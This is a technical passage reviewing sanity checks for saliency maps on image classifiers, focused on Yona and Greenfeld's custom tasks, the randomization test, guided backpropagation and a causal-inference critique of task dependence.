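They tested this on 200 images with VGG-16, ResNet-50 (a deeper convolutional network) and a small network. The SSIM between the maps for the correct class and a random class was very close to 1 for the insensitive methods and between 0.4 and 0.8 for the others. Of the methods with modified backward rules, only DeepLIFT passed. It propagates differences from a reference image backward and lets positive and negative contributions affect each other. Guided backpropagation also failed, but the matrix argument does not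 cover its extra ReLU, so the reason is the one Nie and colleagues give.

Sixt and colleagues suggest that few people had noticed the problem partly because each image in MNIST, ImageNet and CIFAR (a collection of small photographs) contains only one class of object. This is close to Yona and Greenfeld's complaint, but here it helps the methods, because a map that marks the only object looks correct even if it marks the same object whatever the class.

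### A picture of what gets through

Zheng, Sang and Xu (2025), in *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective*, interpret these maps more favourably. They show that guided backpropagation, LRP and two related methods all discard backward terms that point away from the network's current activations, and that any rule that does this makes the map look more like the image. They argue that such a map shows the input information the network uses, rather than scoring how much each pixel matters. An untrained network uses nearly the whole photograph. In their example of a trained network, the outline of a bird remains, while the leaves and branches behind it disappear because they do not activate the higher layers.

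Their proof needs weaker assumptions than the 2018 one. The filters must be equally likely to point in any direction, but they don't have to be Gaussian. To test this, they filled VGG-16 with weights from three distributions. Filters drawn from a ring, which meet this condition but are not Gaussian, gave maps as close to the image as Gaussian filters did. Drawing every weight uniformly between −1 and 1, which makes filters more likely to point along the diagonals, gave maps that were clearly further from the image and had distorted colours.

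Zheng and colleagues also found that the maps lost much of their content when they set most of the later layers' weights to zero instead of randomizing them. In a dense layer they kept only 0.25% of the inputs, and in a convolutional layer only the first row and column of each filter. This suggests that the maps don't ignore every change to the later layers. Random weights seem to be a special case, because they let nearly everything through.

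The phrase "information that the network uses" overstates what the map shows. The map shows what gets through the convolutional layers, and the dense layers may give some of that no weight. The map may also leave out information the network needs. Zheng and colleagues fed guided backpropagation maps back into a CIFAR-10 classifier as if they were images. The evidence for the decision stayed much the same for one group of images but changed considerably for another, and the classifier made more errors on that second group.

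### Untrained networks and objects

Cao and Wu (2021), in *A Random CNN Sees Objects*, looked at the activations of untrained networks directly rather than through a saliency method. They added up the feature maps of the last convolutional layer and treated every position above the average as part of the object. They counted the resulting box as correct if the area it shared with the labelled box was at least 50% of the area the two covered together. They repeated this with three sets of random weights on ImageNet and on CUB-200, a collection of bird photographs.

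| Network or baseline | Correct boxes, ImageNet (%) | Correct boxes, CUB-200 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, trained | 51.9 | 44.8 |
| ResNet-50, untrained | 48.2 | 41.8 |
| Inception v3, untrained | 52.2 | 49.6 |
| VGG-16, untrained | 40.8 | 33.5 |
| AlexNet, untrained | 34.6 | 24.8 |
| The whole image as the box | 38.8 | 19.1 |
| Detector trained on labelled boxes | 58.9 | 96.2 |

The ImageNet figures are less impressive than they look, because a box around the whole image is already right 38.8% of the time. VGG-16 barely beats that, and AlexNet, an older and shallower network, does worse. The effect is much clearer on the bird photographs. It is also strong in Inception v3, the network that Adebayo and colleagues used for ImageNet, so Yona and Greenfeld's suspicion about the ImageNet photographs has some support.

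Cao and Wu suspect that backgrounds have less texture than objects, and that ReLUs switch off more often in regions without texture as the network gets deeper. The untrained ResNet-50's score on birds fell from 41.8% to 22.6% when they replaced the ReLUs with sigmoids, which level off for large values, and to 30.5% when they kept only the first of the network's five stages. But replacing the ReLUs with softplus, a smooth version that never quite reaches zero, raised the score to 51.6%, so the effect does not require units to switch off completely.

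An untrained network locates objects less well when its feature maps are weighted by class. Cao and Wu also tried class activation mapping (CAM), the forerunner of Grad-CAM. CAM weights each feature map by its contribution to a class, then adds the maps up. It found 52.9% of the objects in ImageNet with trained weights and 33.8% with random weights, which is fewer than a box around the whole image finds. Random class weights may obscure the untrained feature maps' response to the object, which would explain why Grad-CAM passed the 2018 test even on photographs of a single object.

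### How much of the image remains

An untrained network also retains more of the image than a trained one. *A Powerful Generative Model Using Random Weights for the Deep Image Representation* (2016) reconstructed photographs from the layers of a VGG network and got closer to the originals when the weights were random. It could rarely recover even the contours from the trained network's fifth pooling layer. *Randomness in Deconvolutional Networks for Visual Representation* (2017) found that reconstruction error rose significantly with depth in a trained VGG but only slowly in a random one.

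In *Layer-wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks*, Spiridonov, Rahmansetayesh and Baldi (October 2026) measured how much of each layer's input can be recovered from its output. They passed patches of a layer's input through the layer and fitted a linear decoder to reconstruct the patches from the output. Their score is the share of the patches' variance that the decoder recovers on new images. They then replaced the layer's trained weights with random ones, gave it the same patches and fitted a new decoder.

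Averaged over layers, the trained weights preserved less than the random ones in 10 of 13 models, but the differences were small. They ranged from −0.103 in AlexNet to +0.039 in a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, with −0.029 for VGG-16 on ImageNet. Spiridonov and colleagues treat differences smaller than about 0.01 as within the method's error, and several of the ten are that small. These results don't contradict the older reconstructions, because small losses can add up over many layers, and the random layer here still received its input from trained layers below it.

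In their most relevant experiment, they transferred one property of the trained weights at a time to a random layer. Making the random layer's units fire as rarely as the trained layer's lowered the score in all 13 models. This fits the account of Nie and colleagues, in which trained layers lose patches because their ReLUs are off more often. Other properties of the trained weights had the opposite effect. Copying their singular vectors, the directions in the input that the layer picks out, raised the score in 11 models. So training does not simply discard information, and a region missing from a guided backpropagation map may still be partly recoverable from the layer's output.

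### A prediction for custom tasks

Suppose an image contains a target and a distractor. An untrained convolutional network responds to both, so its guided backpropagation map should show both. If training makes the convolutional layers stop responding to the distractor, its patches disappear from the map, as the leaves behind the bird did. The maps for the trained and untrained networks then differ, so guided backpropagation passes the test, even if its map would be the same for every class. In Yona and Greenfeld's pairs of photographs, as predicted, the map showed both objects for an untrained network and only the target for one trained on the task.

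However, a task's designer can't guarantee that the convolutional layers will suppress the distractor. The dense layers can give it no weight instead. The network's classifications would be just as accurate, but its guided backpropagation map would show both objects, and the method would fail the test. This seems more likely if the target and the distractor are made of similar strokes or edges, because filters that respond to one will respond to the other. It also seems more likely in VGG-16, which has three dense layers, than in ResNet-18, which has one. Experimenters could check for this by adding up the feature maps of the last convolutional layer, as Cao and Wu did, and seeing whether the distractor still stands out.

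The gradient map should pass in either case, because it is noise for an untrained network, and almost any map of a trained network differs from noise.

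## Digits with one half deleted

Yona and Greenfeld made their first custom task by changing MNIST as little as possible. They deleted the bottom half of each image with probability one half, and trained a convolutional network to classify each image as intact or altered. The network reached perfect accuracy on this easy task. They then compared its saliency maps with those of an untrained network of the same architecture.

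According to the paper's text, the bottom half of each digit was deleted, but according to the figure's caption, it was the top half, so one of them must be wrong. Which half was deleted doesn't affect whether two saliency maps differ, but it determines which half of a correct map should be bright.

### Where a correct map should be bright

When the task is to detect a missing bottom half, a network only needs to check for ink there. Recognizing the digit would require strokes from most of the image, because the top half of a 9 could belong to an 8 and its bottom half to a 7. The strokes in the top half don't help detect the deletion, because every image in the task has them. For an intact digit, the lower strokes are therefore the target and the upper strokes are the distractor. An untrained network should respond to both.

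More than one saliency map could be correct for this task. A few lit pixels below the middle are enough to show that the image is intact, so the network might check only a narrow band, or only the places where strokes cross the middle line. A map with one bright spot could therefore be as correct as a map of the whole lower half. The network might also estimate the total amount of ink, in which case a correct map would mark the entire digit. That method can't be perfectly accurate, though, because half of a boldly written 0 has more ink than a whole thin 1.

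### Marking something that isn't there

For an altered image, the evidence is the absence of ink. In *What is Missing?*, Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and colleagues (2026) say that a unit encodes the absence of a concept if adding the concept to the image lowers the unit's activation. The score for "altered" fits this definition because adding ink to the lower half should lower the score. Hesse and colleagues also point out that saliency methods highlight features that are present in the image, so they can't show a missing feature.

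An image with four pixels shows what goes wrong. Let $x_1,x_2$ be the top half and $x_3,x_4$ the bottom half, and suppose training has produced the scores

$$f_{\text{intact}}=\mathrm{ReLU}(x_3+x_4)\qquad f_{\text{altered}}=1-\mathrm{ReLU}(x_3+x_4)$$

The intact digit is $(1,0,1,0)$ and the altered one is $(1,0,0,0)$. The network classifies both correctly.

| Image | Score to explain | Gradient map | Guided backpropagation | Gradient times input |
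|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | "intact" | (0, 0, 1, 1) | (0, 0, 1, 1) | (0, 0, 1, 0) |
| Altered | "altered" | (0, 0, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 0, 0) |
| Intact | "altered" | (0, 0, −1, −1) | (0, 0, 0, 0) | (0, 0, −1, 0) |

On the altered image, all three maps are blank because the black pixels leave the ReLU off, so no signal gets back to them. This result depends on how the network computes its score. If the score for "altered" were $\mathrm{ReLU}(1-x_3-x_4)$, the ReLU would be on, and both the gradient map and guided backpropagation would assign −1 to each of the two black pixels.

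Methods that multiply by the image can't mark these black pixels, however the network is wired. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (2020) shows that integrated gradients can't highlight pixels that match the baseline's colour, so replacing a black baseline with another colour only moves the problem to that colour. As *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) explains, any value used to represent a missing feature is also a value that a real feature could have. In the half-digit task, black is both the usual value for a missing feature and what the network has to detect.

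As a remedy, Hesse and colleagues compute the map for a class on an image from a different class, as in the last row of the table. The gradient map and gradient times input give the lower stroke a negative value, which correctly indicates that ink there counts against "altered". This works only if the method keeps the signs of its values and lets negative signals through. Guided backpropagation blocks the negative signal here, so its map is blank.

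Yona and Greenfeld avoid the problem by basing their argument on intact digits, where the evidence is ink that a map can mark.

### What guided backpropagation showed

For an intact digit, the network trained on the half-digit task produced a guided backpropagation map that was clearly different from the untrained network's. Yona and Greenfeld treat the difference between trained and untrained maps on the ordinary MNIST task as approximately zero. They show example maps but report no similarity scores. For the half-digit task, they show only guided backpropagation, the method whose 2018 assessment they want to overturn.

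The ordinary-task half of the comparison comes from Adebayo and colleagues. A bug that Sixt and colleagues found in the 2018 code may have made the maps from trained and untrained models look more alike than they were. The maps probably still look similar, since both should show most of the digit.

A convolutional filter responds to a stroke in the same way wherever the stroke lies, so the filters can't easily learn to ignore the top half. The network presumably discounts the top half in its dense layers, which have a separate weight for each position. In Nie and colleagues' experiments with VGG-16, the dense layers hardly affected the guided backpropagation map.

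A small network may behave differently. Suppose each half contains the same stroke, and the positive weights leading back to the lower stroke add up to 4, while those leading back to the upper stroke add up to 0.2. Guided backpropagation then makes the lower stroke twenty times as bright. In an untrained network, the two sums would be about equal. If this guess is right, the half-digit result also shows that dense layers can affect guided backpropagation's output when the label depends on position.

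### The causal argument

Yona and Greenfeld present their objection as a problem of causal inference. They draw a graph with four variables, in which an arrow means that one variable may influence another. $T$ is the task, meaning a distribution of images and labels. $X$ is the image, $M$ is the choice between a trained and an untrained network, and $S$ is the saliency map. The task influences the trained network and supplies the images, and the map depends on the image and the network:

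$$T\rightarrow M,\qquad T\rightarrow X,\qquad X\rightarrow S,\qquad M\rightarrow S$$

They want to measure the effect of $M$ on $S$ for a given image, but $M$ and $S$ could be related for some other reason.

For example, suppose doctors give a drug mainly to older patients, who die more often anyway. Comparing people who took the drug with people who didn't then mixes the effect of the drug with the effect of age. Age connects the drug to the deaths by a second route, called a back-door path because it starts with an arrow pointing into the treatment. Comparing patients of the same age closes the path. More generally, by the back-door criterion, a set of variables is adequate to hold fixed if it closes every back-door path and includes nothing that the treatment affects.

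In their graph, the back-door path is $M\leftarrow T\rightarrow X\rightarrow S$. They close it by holding the task fixed, comparing the maps within each task and then averaging over tasks:

$$\Lambda(x)=\sum_t\big(S(x;M_t)-S(x;M')\big)\,P(T=t\mid X=x)$$

Here $M_t$ is the network trained on task $t$ and $M'$ is the untrained one. If ordinary MNIST is the only task, the sum has one term, the comparison Adebayo and colleagues made. Yona and Greenfeld see no reason to use only that task, since a method is most likely to fail for the wrong reason on standard tasks.

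They consider the two MNIST tasks equally likely, and note only that an intact digit has a non-zero probability under both. The exact weights are easy to work out. Every image in the ordinary task is intact, but only half of the images in the custom task are. The probability of drawing a particular digit cancels, which leaves

$$P(\text{ordinary}\mid\text{intact})=\frac{\tfrac12\cdot 1}{\tfrac12\cdot 1+\tfrac12\cdot\tfrac12}=\frac23,\qquad P(\text{half-digit}\mid\text{intact})=\frac13$$

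Suppose a pixel on an upper stroke has a saliency of 0.9 for the untrained network, 0.9 for the digit reader and 0.1 for the half-digit network. Then $\Lambda=\tfrac23\cdot 0+\tfrac13\cdot(-0.8)\approx-0.27$. This isn't zero, so the method is sensitive to the model by this criterion.

However, the weights don't depend on the saliency method. If the designers had deleted the bottom half of nine images in ten, an intact digit would give the custom task a weight of only 1/11, and the same pixel would have a value of −0.07. The size of $\Lambda$ therefore can't measure how sensitive a method is, though the designers' argument needs only a non-zero effect.

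### Does the task really confound the comparison?

They define the effect for a fixed image, and the back-door path runs through the image. Cinelli, Forney and Pearl (2022), in *A Crash Course in Good and Bad Controls*, explain that fixing the middle variable of a chain blocks the path. Like this graph, one of their basic examples has a common cause that reaches the outcome only through a variable the researcher can hold fixed. Fixing that variable is enough, even though it isn't itself a common cause. In the graph as drawn, fixing the image therefore blocks the back-door path, and the task doesn't confound the effect.

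The graph also fits the experiment badly. Yona and Greenfeld found that the same intact digit gives different maps for two trained networks, one trained on each task. But they define $M$ only as trained or untrained. If the graph were missing no arrows, the image and $M$ would determine the map, and the task could not change it.

There are two ways to repair the graph. In the first, $M$ stands for the network's weights. The task then influences the map only through the weights and the image, so fixing the image is again enough. In the second, $M$ remains a choice between the two networks, and the graph gets an extra arrow from the task to the map. The task would then be a confounder if it influenced which network the researcher picked. It doesn't, because the researcher runs both networks on every image and computes both maps.

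Passing one image through two networks is an experiment, so it doesn't require an assumption that an observational study would need. In *On the Relationship Between Explanation and Prediction*, Karimi, Muandet and colleagues (2022) studied how training settings, such as the choice of optimizer, affect saliency maps. Retraining a network under every combination of settings would have taken too much computation, so they used 30,000 small networks that others had already trained. To interpret differences between those networks as causal, they had to assume that nothing else had influenced both the settings and the maps.

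The task does change the size of the effect. Epidemiologists use the term effect modification when the effect of a treatment depends on a third variable. In *A proposal for capturing interaction and effect modification using DAGs*, Attia, Holliday and Oldmeadow (2022) give the example of a gene that alters how fast the body breaks down a drug. They would reserve the term for cases in which the third variable has no effect of its own on the outcome. The half-digit task fits this strict definition because, for a fixed image, changing the task does not change the map of an untrained network, which has never seen a label.

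If the task were a confounder, the 2018 comparison would be wrong even for MNIST, and a suitable adjustment would correct it. If the task is an effect modifier, the comparison is correct for MNIST but may not hold for other tasks. Averaging over tasks would then hide the differences, so it makes sense to report each task separately. Yona and Greenfeld come close to this in their discussion, where they call the tests "distribution-dependent", a better description than confounding.

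The effect depends on the network as well as the task. Karimi and colleagues found that the networks' predictions influenced the maps less in their best-performing networks than in weaker ones, so the same saliency method could look more or less sensitive depending on how well the network was trained.

### Differences that cancel

The formula for $\Lambda$ also has a technical weakness, because it adds up signed differences. Suppose that a pixel gets 0.5 for the untrained network, 0.4 for the digit reader and 0.7 for the half-digit network. The map changed in both cases, but

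$$\tfrac23(-0.1)+\tfrac13(+0.2)=0$$

Attia and colleagues discuss the same possibility for treatments that help some people and harm others, and think exact cancellation is probably rare. It would be even rarer for a whole saliency map, because every pixel would have to cancel at once. Partial cancellation is more plausible and would make a method look less sensitive than it is. So although a non-zero $\Lambda$ proves that the map depends on the weights, a $\Lambda$ of zero doesn't prove that the map is independent of them.

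The repair is to turn each difference into a distance before averaging. Karimi and colleagues do this with

$$d(a,b)=k(a,a)-2k(a,b)+k(b,b)$$

where $a$ and $b$ are two maps and $k$ is a kernel, a function that measures how similar they are. If $k$ multiplies the maps pixel by pixel and adds up the products, $d$ is the ordinary squared distance. For the pixel above, the average becomes $\tfrac23\cdot 0.01+\tfrac13\cdot 0.04=0.02$. No term can be negative, so the average is zero only if the map didn't change on any task. Their relative results hardly depended on which kernel they used.

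### What one custom task can prove

These problems don't affect the simplest use of the half-digit task. If a method ignores the weights, its map of an image is the same for any two networks with the same architecture. One image with clearly different maps for two such networks is therefore enough to show that the method uses the weights, and this argument needs no graph, weights or average.

It refutes only the general claim, though. Someone debugging a digit classifier may want to know whether the network has learned anything. A saliency map that looks the same before and after training can't show this, whether the similarity comes from the method or the images. Adebayo and colleagues proposed rejecting a method for any task that depends on a change the method doesn't detect, and that rule would still exclude guided backpropagation from this task. But they can't extend the verdict from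 MNIST to every other use.

A map that differs from the untrained network's may still be wrong. In the four-pixel image, suppose the untrained network's map is $(1,1,1,1)$. The correct map for the half-digit network, $(0,0,1,1)$, differs from it in two pixels, but so does $(1,1,0,0)$, which marks the half that doesn't matter. Comparing them with the untrained network's map therefore doesn't show which is correct. That requires comparing them with the reference map, which Yona and Greenfeld use more extensively in their tasks with two objects in one image.

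### Too weak to rank methods

Yona and Greenfeld agree with the premise of the original test, that nobody should debug a model with a method that doesn't depend on it. But they argue that this condition, when properly tested, may be too weak to distinguish between existing methods. Guided backpropagation and the gradient map both pass the modified test, so it gives no reason to prefer either.

The repaired test is weaker than the original, which rejected any method that failed on a standard dataset. A method now passes if its map changes on any task at all, and a determined designer can probably find such a task for any method that uses the weights. Only something like an edge detector, which ignores the weights, is sure to fail. Ruling out such methods is still useful, but almost every published method uses the weights in some way.

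Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, later found much the same thing without custom tasks. The maps of all ten methods they tested changed to some degree when they randomized the network, so all ten passed if the test is treated as pass or fail. The rankings were unstable, though. Guided backpropagation moved above the gradient map and SmoothGrad when they scored how much more complex a map became after full randomization instead of how similar it stayed. They also included a fake method that returned random numbers, which should have come last every time, but in some settings Grad-CAM, SmoothGrad or a version of LRP scored slightly lower.

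A good score on the randomization test doesn't predict a good score on other tests either. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, blurred parts of each image to check whether the parts a map scored highest mattered most to the network's output. Guided backpropagation and several versions of LRP did substantially better than the gradient map, gradient times input and integrated gradients, nearly the reverse of their order in the randomization test. Some of the team had helped invent LRP, so they had a stake in the outcome, and a partly blurred photograph is an unusual input for a network. But the two rankings differ so much that it is hard to see how the randomization test could be a general measure of quality.

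Binder and colleagues give a second reason why a good method might fail. If a network's lower layers don't respond to a region, the output can't depend on that region, whatever weights the higher layers have. A correct map should therefore leave the region dark both before and after the top layers are randomized. This objection applies only to partial randomization, so it doesn't apply to the half-digit comparison, which uses a fully untrained network.

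### How others took it up

In *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?*, Chaszczewicz (2023) describes three stages that research on explanation methods tends to go through. First, someone proposes a method and demonstrates it in a simple setting. Then new experiments cast doubt on it. Finally, further evaluations contradict each other until nobody can say which method suits which purpose. For saliency maps, Chaszczewicz places the 2018 test in the second stage and Yona and Greenfeld's reply, the half-digit paper, in the third.

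Chaszczewicz concludes that a failed randomization test shows that the network's architecture is enough to produce something that looks like an explanation for some combinations of method and task, not that the method is insensitive to the weights in general. This is a fair reading, and the interaction it emphasizes between method, model and task is effect modification, though Chaszczewicz doesn't call it that. But it leaves out that the test fails only if the trained network's map also looks like the untrained one's, which depends on what the labels required the network to learn.

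Sarpong and Commey still describe the randomization and label-shuffling tests as necessary but not sufficient, meaning that a method has to pass them to count as an explanation but may pass and be uninformative. They are right that passing isn't sufficient, but even a correct method could fail on MNIST. A method therefore has to pass on at least one task, but not on any particular one.

Hedström and colleagues cite Yona and Greenfeld as evidence that results vary with the task, and respond by testing on ImageNet, MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, the same three datasets used in 2018. Adding datasets in which the label usually belongs to the one object in the picture makes the results more stable, but it does little to answer the objection based on the half-digit task.

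## Two objects in one image, one of which sets the label

It is hard to check a saliency map against half a digit, because several different maps could be correct. In their other two custom tasks, Yona and Greenfeld put two whole objects in each image, only one of which determines the label. A correct map for the trained network should highlight that object and not the distractor.

### A digit and a shape

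For the digit-and-shape task, Yona and Greenfeld took MNIST images and randomly added a rectangle, an empty circle or nothing to each. They trained one network to identify the added shape, if any, and another to identify the digit, and both reached a test accuracy of 0.99. They compared both with an untrained network of the same architecture.

Suppose the image shows a 7 and a rectangle. For the shape network, the rectangle is the target and the 7 is the distractor. For the digit network, it is the other way round.

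Some images in this task have no clear reference map. If nothing was added, the shape network's map has no target to mark because the evidence is an absence, as it was for the digits with a missing half. Zeros are also a problem because a 0 looks like an empty circle. The shape network may need the digit's pixels to distinguish a 0 from an added circle, so a correct map could mark the digit too.

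### Pairs of photographs

The paired-photograph task uses Tiny ImageNet, a collection of ImageNet photographs reduced to 64 by 64 pixels. Yona and Greenfeld chose ten classes and split them into two groups:

- acorn, espresso, banana, ice cream, gondola
- wok, cauliflower, space heater, payphone, baboon

Each image combines one random photograph from each group, in random positions. The label is the class of the photograph from the first group, so an espresso with a baboon has the label "espresso". The other photograph is random, so it carries no information about the label. Because the positions vary, the network has to recognize which photograph sets the label and can't succeed by looking at only one side.

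They took a ResNet18 pretrained on ImageNet and fine-tuned it on the pairs, stopping at a test accuracy of about 0.77 (chance for the five labels is 0.20). They compared the fine-tuned network's saliency maps with those of the same network before fine-tuning and with those of an untrained ResNet18.

### Why a distractor makes the test sharper

The ordinary MNIST task can't separate a correct method from one that ignores the weights. Adding a distractor changes this:

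| Image | Network | Map from a correct method | Map from a method that ignores the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digit alone | Trained to name the digit | Digit | Digit |
| Digit alone | Untrained | Digit | Digit |
| Digit and shape | Trained to name the shape | Shape | Both |
| Digit and shape | Trained to name the digit | Digit | Both |
| Digit and shape | Untrained | Both | Both |
| Espresso and baboon | Fine-tuned on pairs | Espresso | Both |
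| Espresso and baboon | Pretrained only | Both | Both |
| Espresso and baboon | Untrained | Both | Both |

A distractor could also clarify the results for gradient times input and integrated gradients, which can mark only lit pixels. If the image contains a lit rectangle as well as a digit, their maps can show whether the network uses the rectangle. Yona and Greenfeld tested only the gradient map and guided backpropagation, because the original test had separated these two methods despite their similarity.

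### What each comparison network controls for

The trained and untrained networks have the same architecture and receive the same image, so any difference between their maps must come from the weights. But training on almost any photographs can change a guided backpropagation map, so a difference doesn't show that the trained network's map reflects this particular task.

The pretrained network is a better comparison than the untrained one because it already has filters suited to photographs. The fine-tuned network started from the same pretrained weights, so the two differ only in what fine-tuning changed. If the baboon is visible in the saliency map before fine-tuning and gone afterwards, general training on photographs can't be the reason.

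The digit-and-shape task uses two networks trained on the same kind of images but with different labels. The target for one network is the distractor for the other, so a saliency method that always marks the larger or brighter object could be right about one network by luck, but not about both.

The expected map for the pretrained network is less certain than it appears in the table. Yona and Greenfeld computed the maps for the true label, "espresso" in this example. All ten classes come from ImageNet, so the pretrained network already has a score for espresso, and a correct map of that score should mostly mark the espresso. They expected the map to mark both photographs, which would make sense if they had already replaced the output layer with a new, still random one for the five labels. They don't say which score they used. If they used the original espresso score, a map that marks both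 photographs may be a fault of the saliency method. Either way, if the map changes after fine-tuning, it depends on the weights.

### What the maps showed

In the examples Yona and Greenfeld print, both methods gave the expected maps. For the digit-and-shape images, the maps marked the shape for one trained network and the digit for the other, and both looked different from the untrained network's map. For the pairs of photographs, the fine-tuned network's maps showed positive saliency only on the espresso, while the pretrained and untrained networks' maps showed it on both photographs.

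Guided backpropagation and the gradient map therefore both pass the test on these tasks. The causal argument requires only a visible difference between the maps for trained and untrained networks. These results go further than those of the half-digit task because the trained networks' maps also match a reference map.

The evidence that the maps are accurate is much weaker than the evidence that they change, though, because accuracy depends on how often the maps are right. Yona and Greenfeld judged the maps by eye, with no similarity score and no count of how many matched the reference. They don't explain how they chose the examples. Adebayo and colleagues warned in 2018 that relying on visual assessment alone can mislead, and Yona and Greenfeld describe evaluation beyond ad hoc visual examination as an unsolved problem.

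They also don't report repeating the comparison with several untrained networks. Doing so probably wouldn't change whether an untrained network responds to both objects. When Cao and Wu drew three sets of random weights for a ResNet-50, its accuracy at locating objects had a standard deviation of only 0.6 percentage points, and their pictures show untrained networks responding to several objects at once. But those results concern activations. The gradient map of an untrained network is noise that changes with every draw, so measuring the difference between maps would require several draws.

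### Counting saliency on each photograph

A simple score was available. Rao, Böhle and Schiele (2022), in *Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods*, used the share of positive saliency that falls on the target:

$$L=\frac{\sum_{p\,\in\,\text{target}}A^+(p)}{\sum_{p}A^+(p)}$$

Here $A^+(p)$ is the saliency of pixel $p$ if it is positive, and 0 otherwise. The score is 1 if all positive saliency falls on the target. For two photographs of equal size, evenly spread saliency gives 0.5. If the fine-tuned network's positive values add up to 36 on the espresso and 4 on the baboon, its score is 0.90. If the pretrained network's add up to 22 and 18, its score is 0.55. The comparison network's score is still necessary because a photograph with more texture may receive more saliency regardless of what the network has learned.

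Rao and colleagues applied this score to grids of four photographs from different ImageNet classes, using a ResNet18 and a VGG11 trained on ImageNet. They chose photographs that the network classified with at least 99% confidence when each was shown alone, then computed a map for the class of one of the four. At the level of pixels, the gradient map, guided backpropagation, integrated gradients and gradient times input all did poorly, with positive saliency nearly as likely to fall outside the correct photograph as inside it.

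*Focus! Rating XAI Methods and Finding Biases* (Arias-Duart, Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues, 2021) reports similar results. In its test, two of the four photographs belong to the target class, so saliency spread evenly across them scores 0.5. For a VGG16 that told cats from dogs with 98.9% accuracy, SmoothGrad scored 0.50, integrated gradients 0.51 and Grad-CAM 0.94.

These results seem to contradict Yona and Greenfeld, who found that the gradient map marked only the target. One likely reason is that their network had trained on pairs and learned to ignore one of the photographs. The networks in the other two studies had trained on single photographs and could recognize every object in the grid, so they are closer to Yona and Greenfeld's pretrained network. A dog in the grid is also evidence against "cat", so it can legitimately affect a cat classifier's score and isn't a true distractor.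 But Yona and Greenfeld's printed examples may also be unusually clean, especially since another experiment found gradient maps that mark a distractor with no information about the label. Scoring the maps of their fine-tuned network would help settle this.

Arias-Duart and colleagues also ran a randomization test on their grids, which shows how much a second object can help. Over 2,812 grids of cats and dogs, Grad-CAM's average score was 0.94 for the trained VGG16 and 0.49 for one with random weights. They also applied cascading randomization to VGG16, ResNet-18 and Inception v3, and resetting only the top layer lowered the score to about 0.5. In the 2018 test on single ImageNet photographs, Grad-CAM's SSIM on Inception v3 stayed high throughout the randomization. The two tests used different scores as well as different images, so the second object may not explain all of the improvement.

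A score based on location can also miss a change in the saliency map. A gradient map could have completely different pixel values before and after training, yet have half of its positive saliency on the target both times. It would score 0.5 for both the untrained and trained networks, even though the map depends on the weights.

### How certain the reference map is

Yona and Greenfeld say they know the correct maps because the network can reach high accuracy only if it attends to one type of object and ignores the other. This is fairly convincing for the digit-and-shape task, where accuracy is 0.99, but less so for the fine-tuned ResNet18, which misclassifies nearly one pair in four (0.77 accuracy).

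The errors could have two causes. The network may respond to the right photograph but classify a blurry acorn as a banana, in which case a correct map still marks the acorn. Or it may respond to the wrong photograph, for example by classifying a cauliflower as ice cream, and then a correct map of the ice cream score should mark the cauliflower. We can't tell from the accuracy how common each kind of error is. Arias-Duart and colleagues found a similar case in a grid with a peacock and an iguana. Some of the Grad-CAM map for "peacock" fell on a round scale on the iguana's jowl, which resembles the eyespot on a peacock's feather. The map may correctly show what the network used, even though it marks part of the wrong animal.

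Yona and Greenfeld computed maps for the network's predicted label on the digits, but for the true label on the photographs. When the network misclassified a pair of photographs, the map was therefore computed for a class the network didn't choose.

Even perfect accuracy wouldn't guarantee that a class score ignores the distractor. Suppose a network computes two scores from a target pixel $t$ and a distractor pixel $d$:

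$$S_A=2t+d\qquad S_B=-t+d$$

The difference between the scores is $3t$, so the distractor never affects which class the model predicts. Yet the gradient map of $S_A$ is $(2,1)$, which gives the distractor half as much saliency as the target. This map is correct, because $d$ does raise $S_A$. Converting the scores to probabilities with a softmax cancels the distractor's effect, so the probability's gradient with respect to $d$ is 0. A designer who wants the distractor to be dark in the reference map should therefore compute the map for the probability or for the difference between scores. Yona and Greenfeld define the gradient map as the derivative of the network's largest output, but they don't say whether the outputs are scores or probabilities.

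*Sanity Simulations for Saliency Methods* argues that nobody knows in advance how complex a model's reasoning will be, however simple the task seems. For the pairs of photographs, an experimenter could check directly, without a saliency method, by keeping the espresso, replacing the baboon with a payphone and seeing whether the output changes. If the output stays nearly the same over many replacements, the network ignores the second photograph and the reference map can be trusted. Yona and Greenfeld don't report doing this check.

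Rao and colleagues guaranteed part of the reference map by passing each photograph through the convolutional layers separately and giving each its own classification layer, so the other photographs could not affect its score. The gradient map and guided backpropagation inevitably placed almost all their saliency on the right photograph, because no signal can travel back to a photograph unconnected to the score. This makes the test too easy for these two methods. Grad-CAM still failed it, because it also marked a second, disconnected photograph of the same class.

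### The target always comes from the same group

Neither task can show whether a map is class-specific. In the paired-photograph task, the first group always determines the label, so fine-tuning does not require the network to learn a score for "baboon". An evaluator therefore cannot compute a map for that score and check whether it shifts to the other photograph. A saliency method could return the same map for all five labels and still highlight the espresso every time.

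The digit-and-shape task has the same limitation. Either object can be the target, but the target changes only when the experimenter switches networks. A map that follows the target from one network to the other depends on the weights, but it may still be the same for every class within each network.

This matters most for guided backpropagation, whose maps hardly changed with the class in experiments by Nie and colleagues and by Sixt and colleagues. Yona and Greenfeld's results don't contradict those findings. Guided backpropagation could help show which object a network has learned to use, even though it can't reliably explain why the network chose "espresso" over "acorn".

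### How the results fit the image-recovery theory

Nie and colleagues' theory correctly predicts that guided backpropagation shows both objects for an untrained network. It also fits the pretrained ResNet18, which learned to recognize both espressos and baboons and so should let patches of both through.

The theory predicts that the gradient map of an untrained network is noise. Yona and Greenfeld describe positive saliency on both photographs, which noise spread over the whole image would produce. On the digit images, the map may seem to mark both the digit and the shape although its values are random, because the gradient can be exactly 0 away from the strokes. This happens if black is 0 and the filters have no added constant, since no filter then responds to a completely black patch.

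Guided backpropagation passed on trained networks, although the theory allowed for it to fail, especially on the digit-and-shape task, where the target and the distractor consist of similar edges. Yona and Greenfeld don't list the layers of the network for that task, so it isn't clear whether its later convolutional layers or its dense layers removed the distractor.

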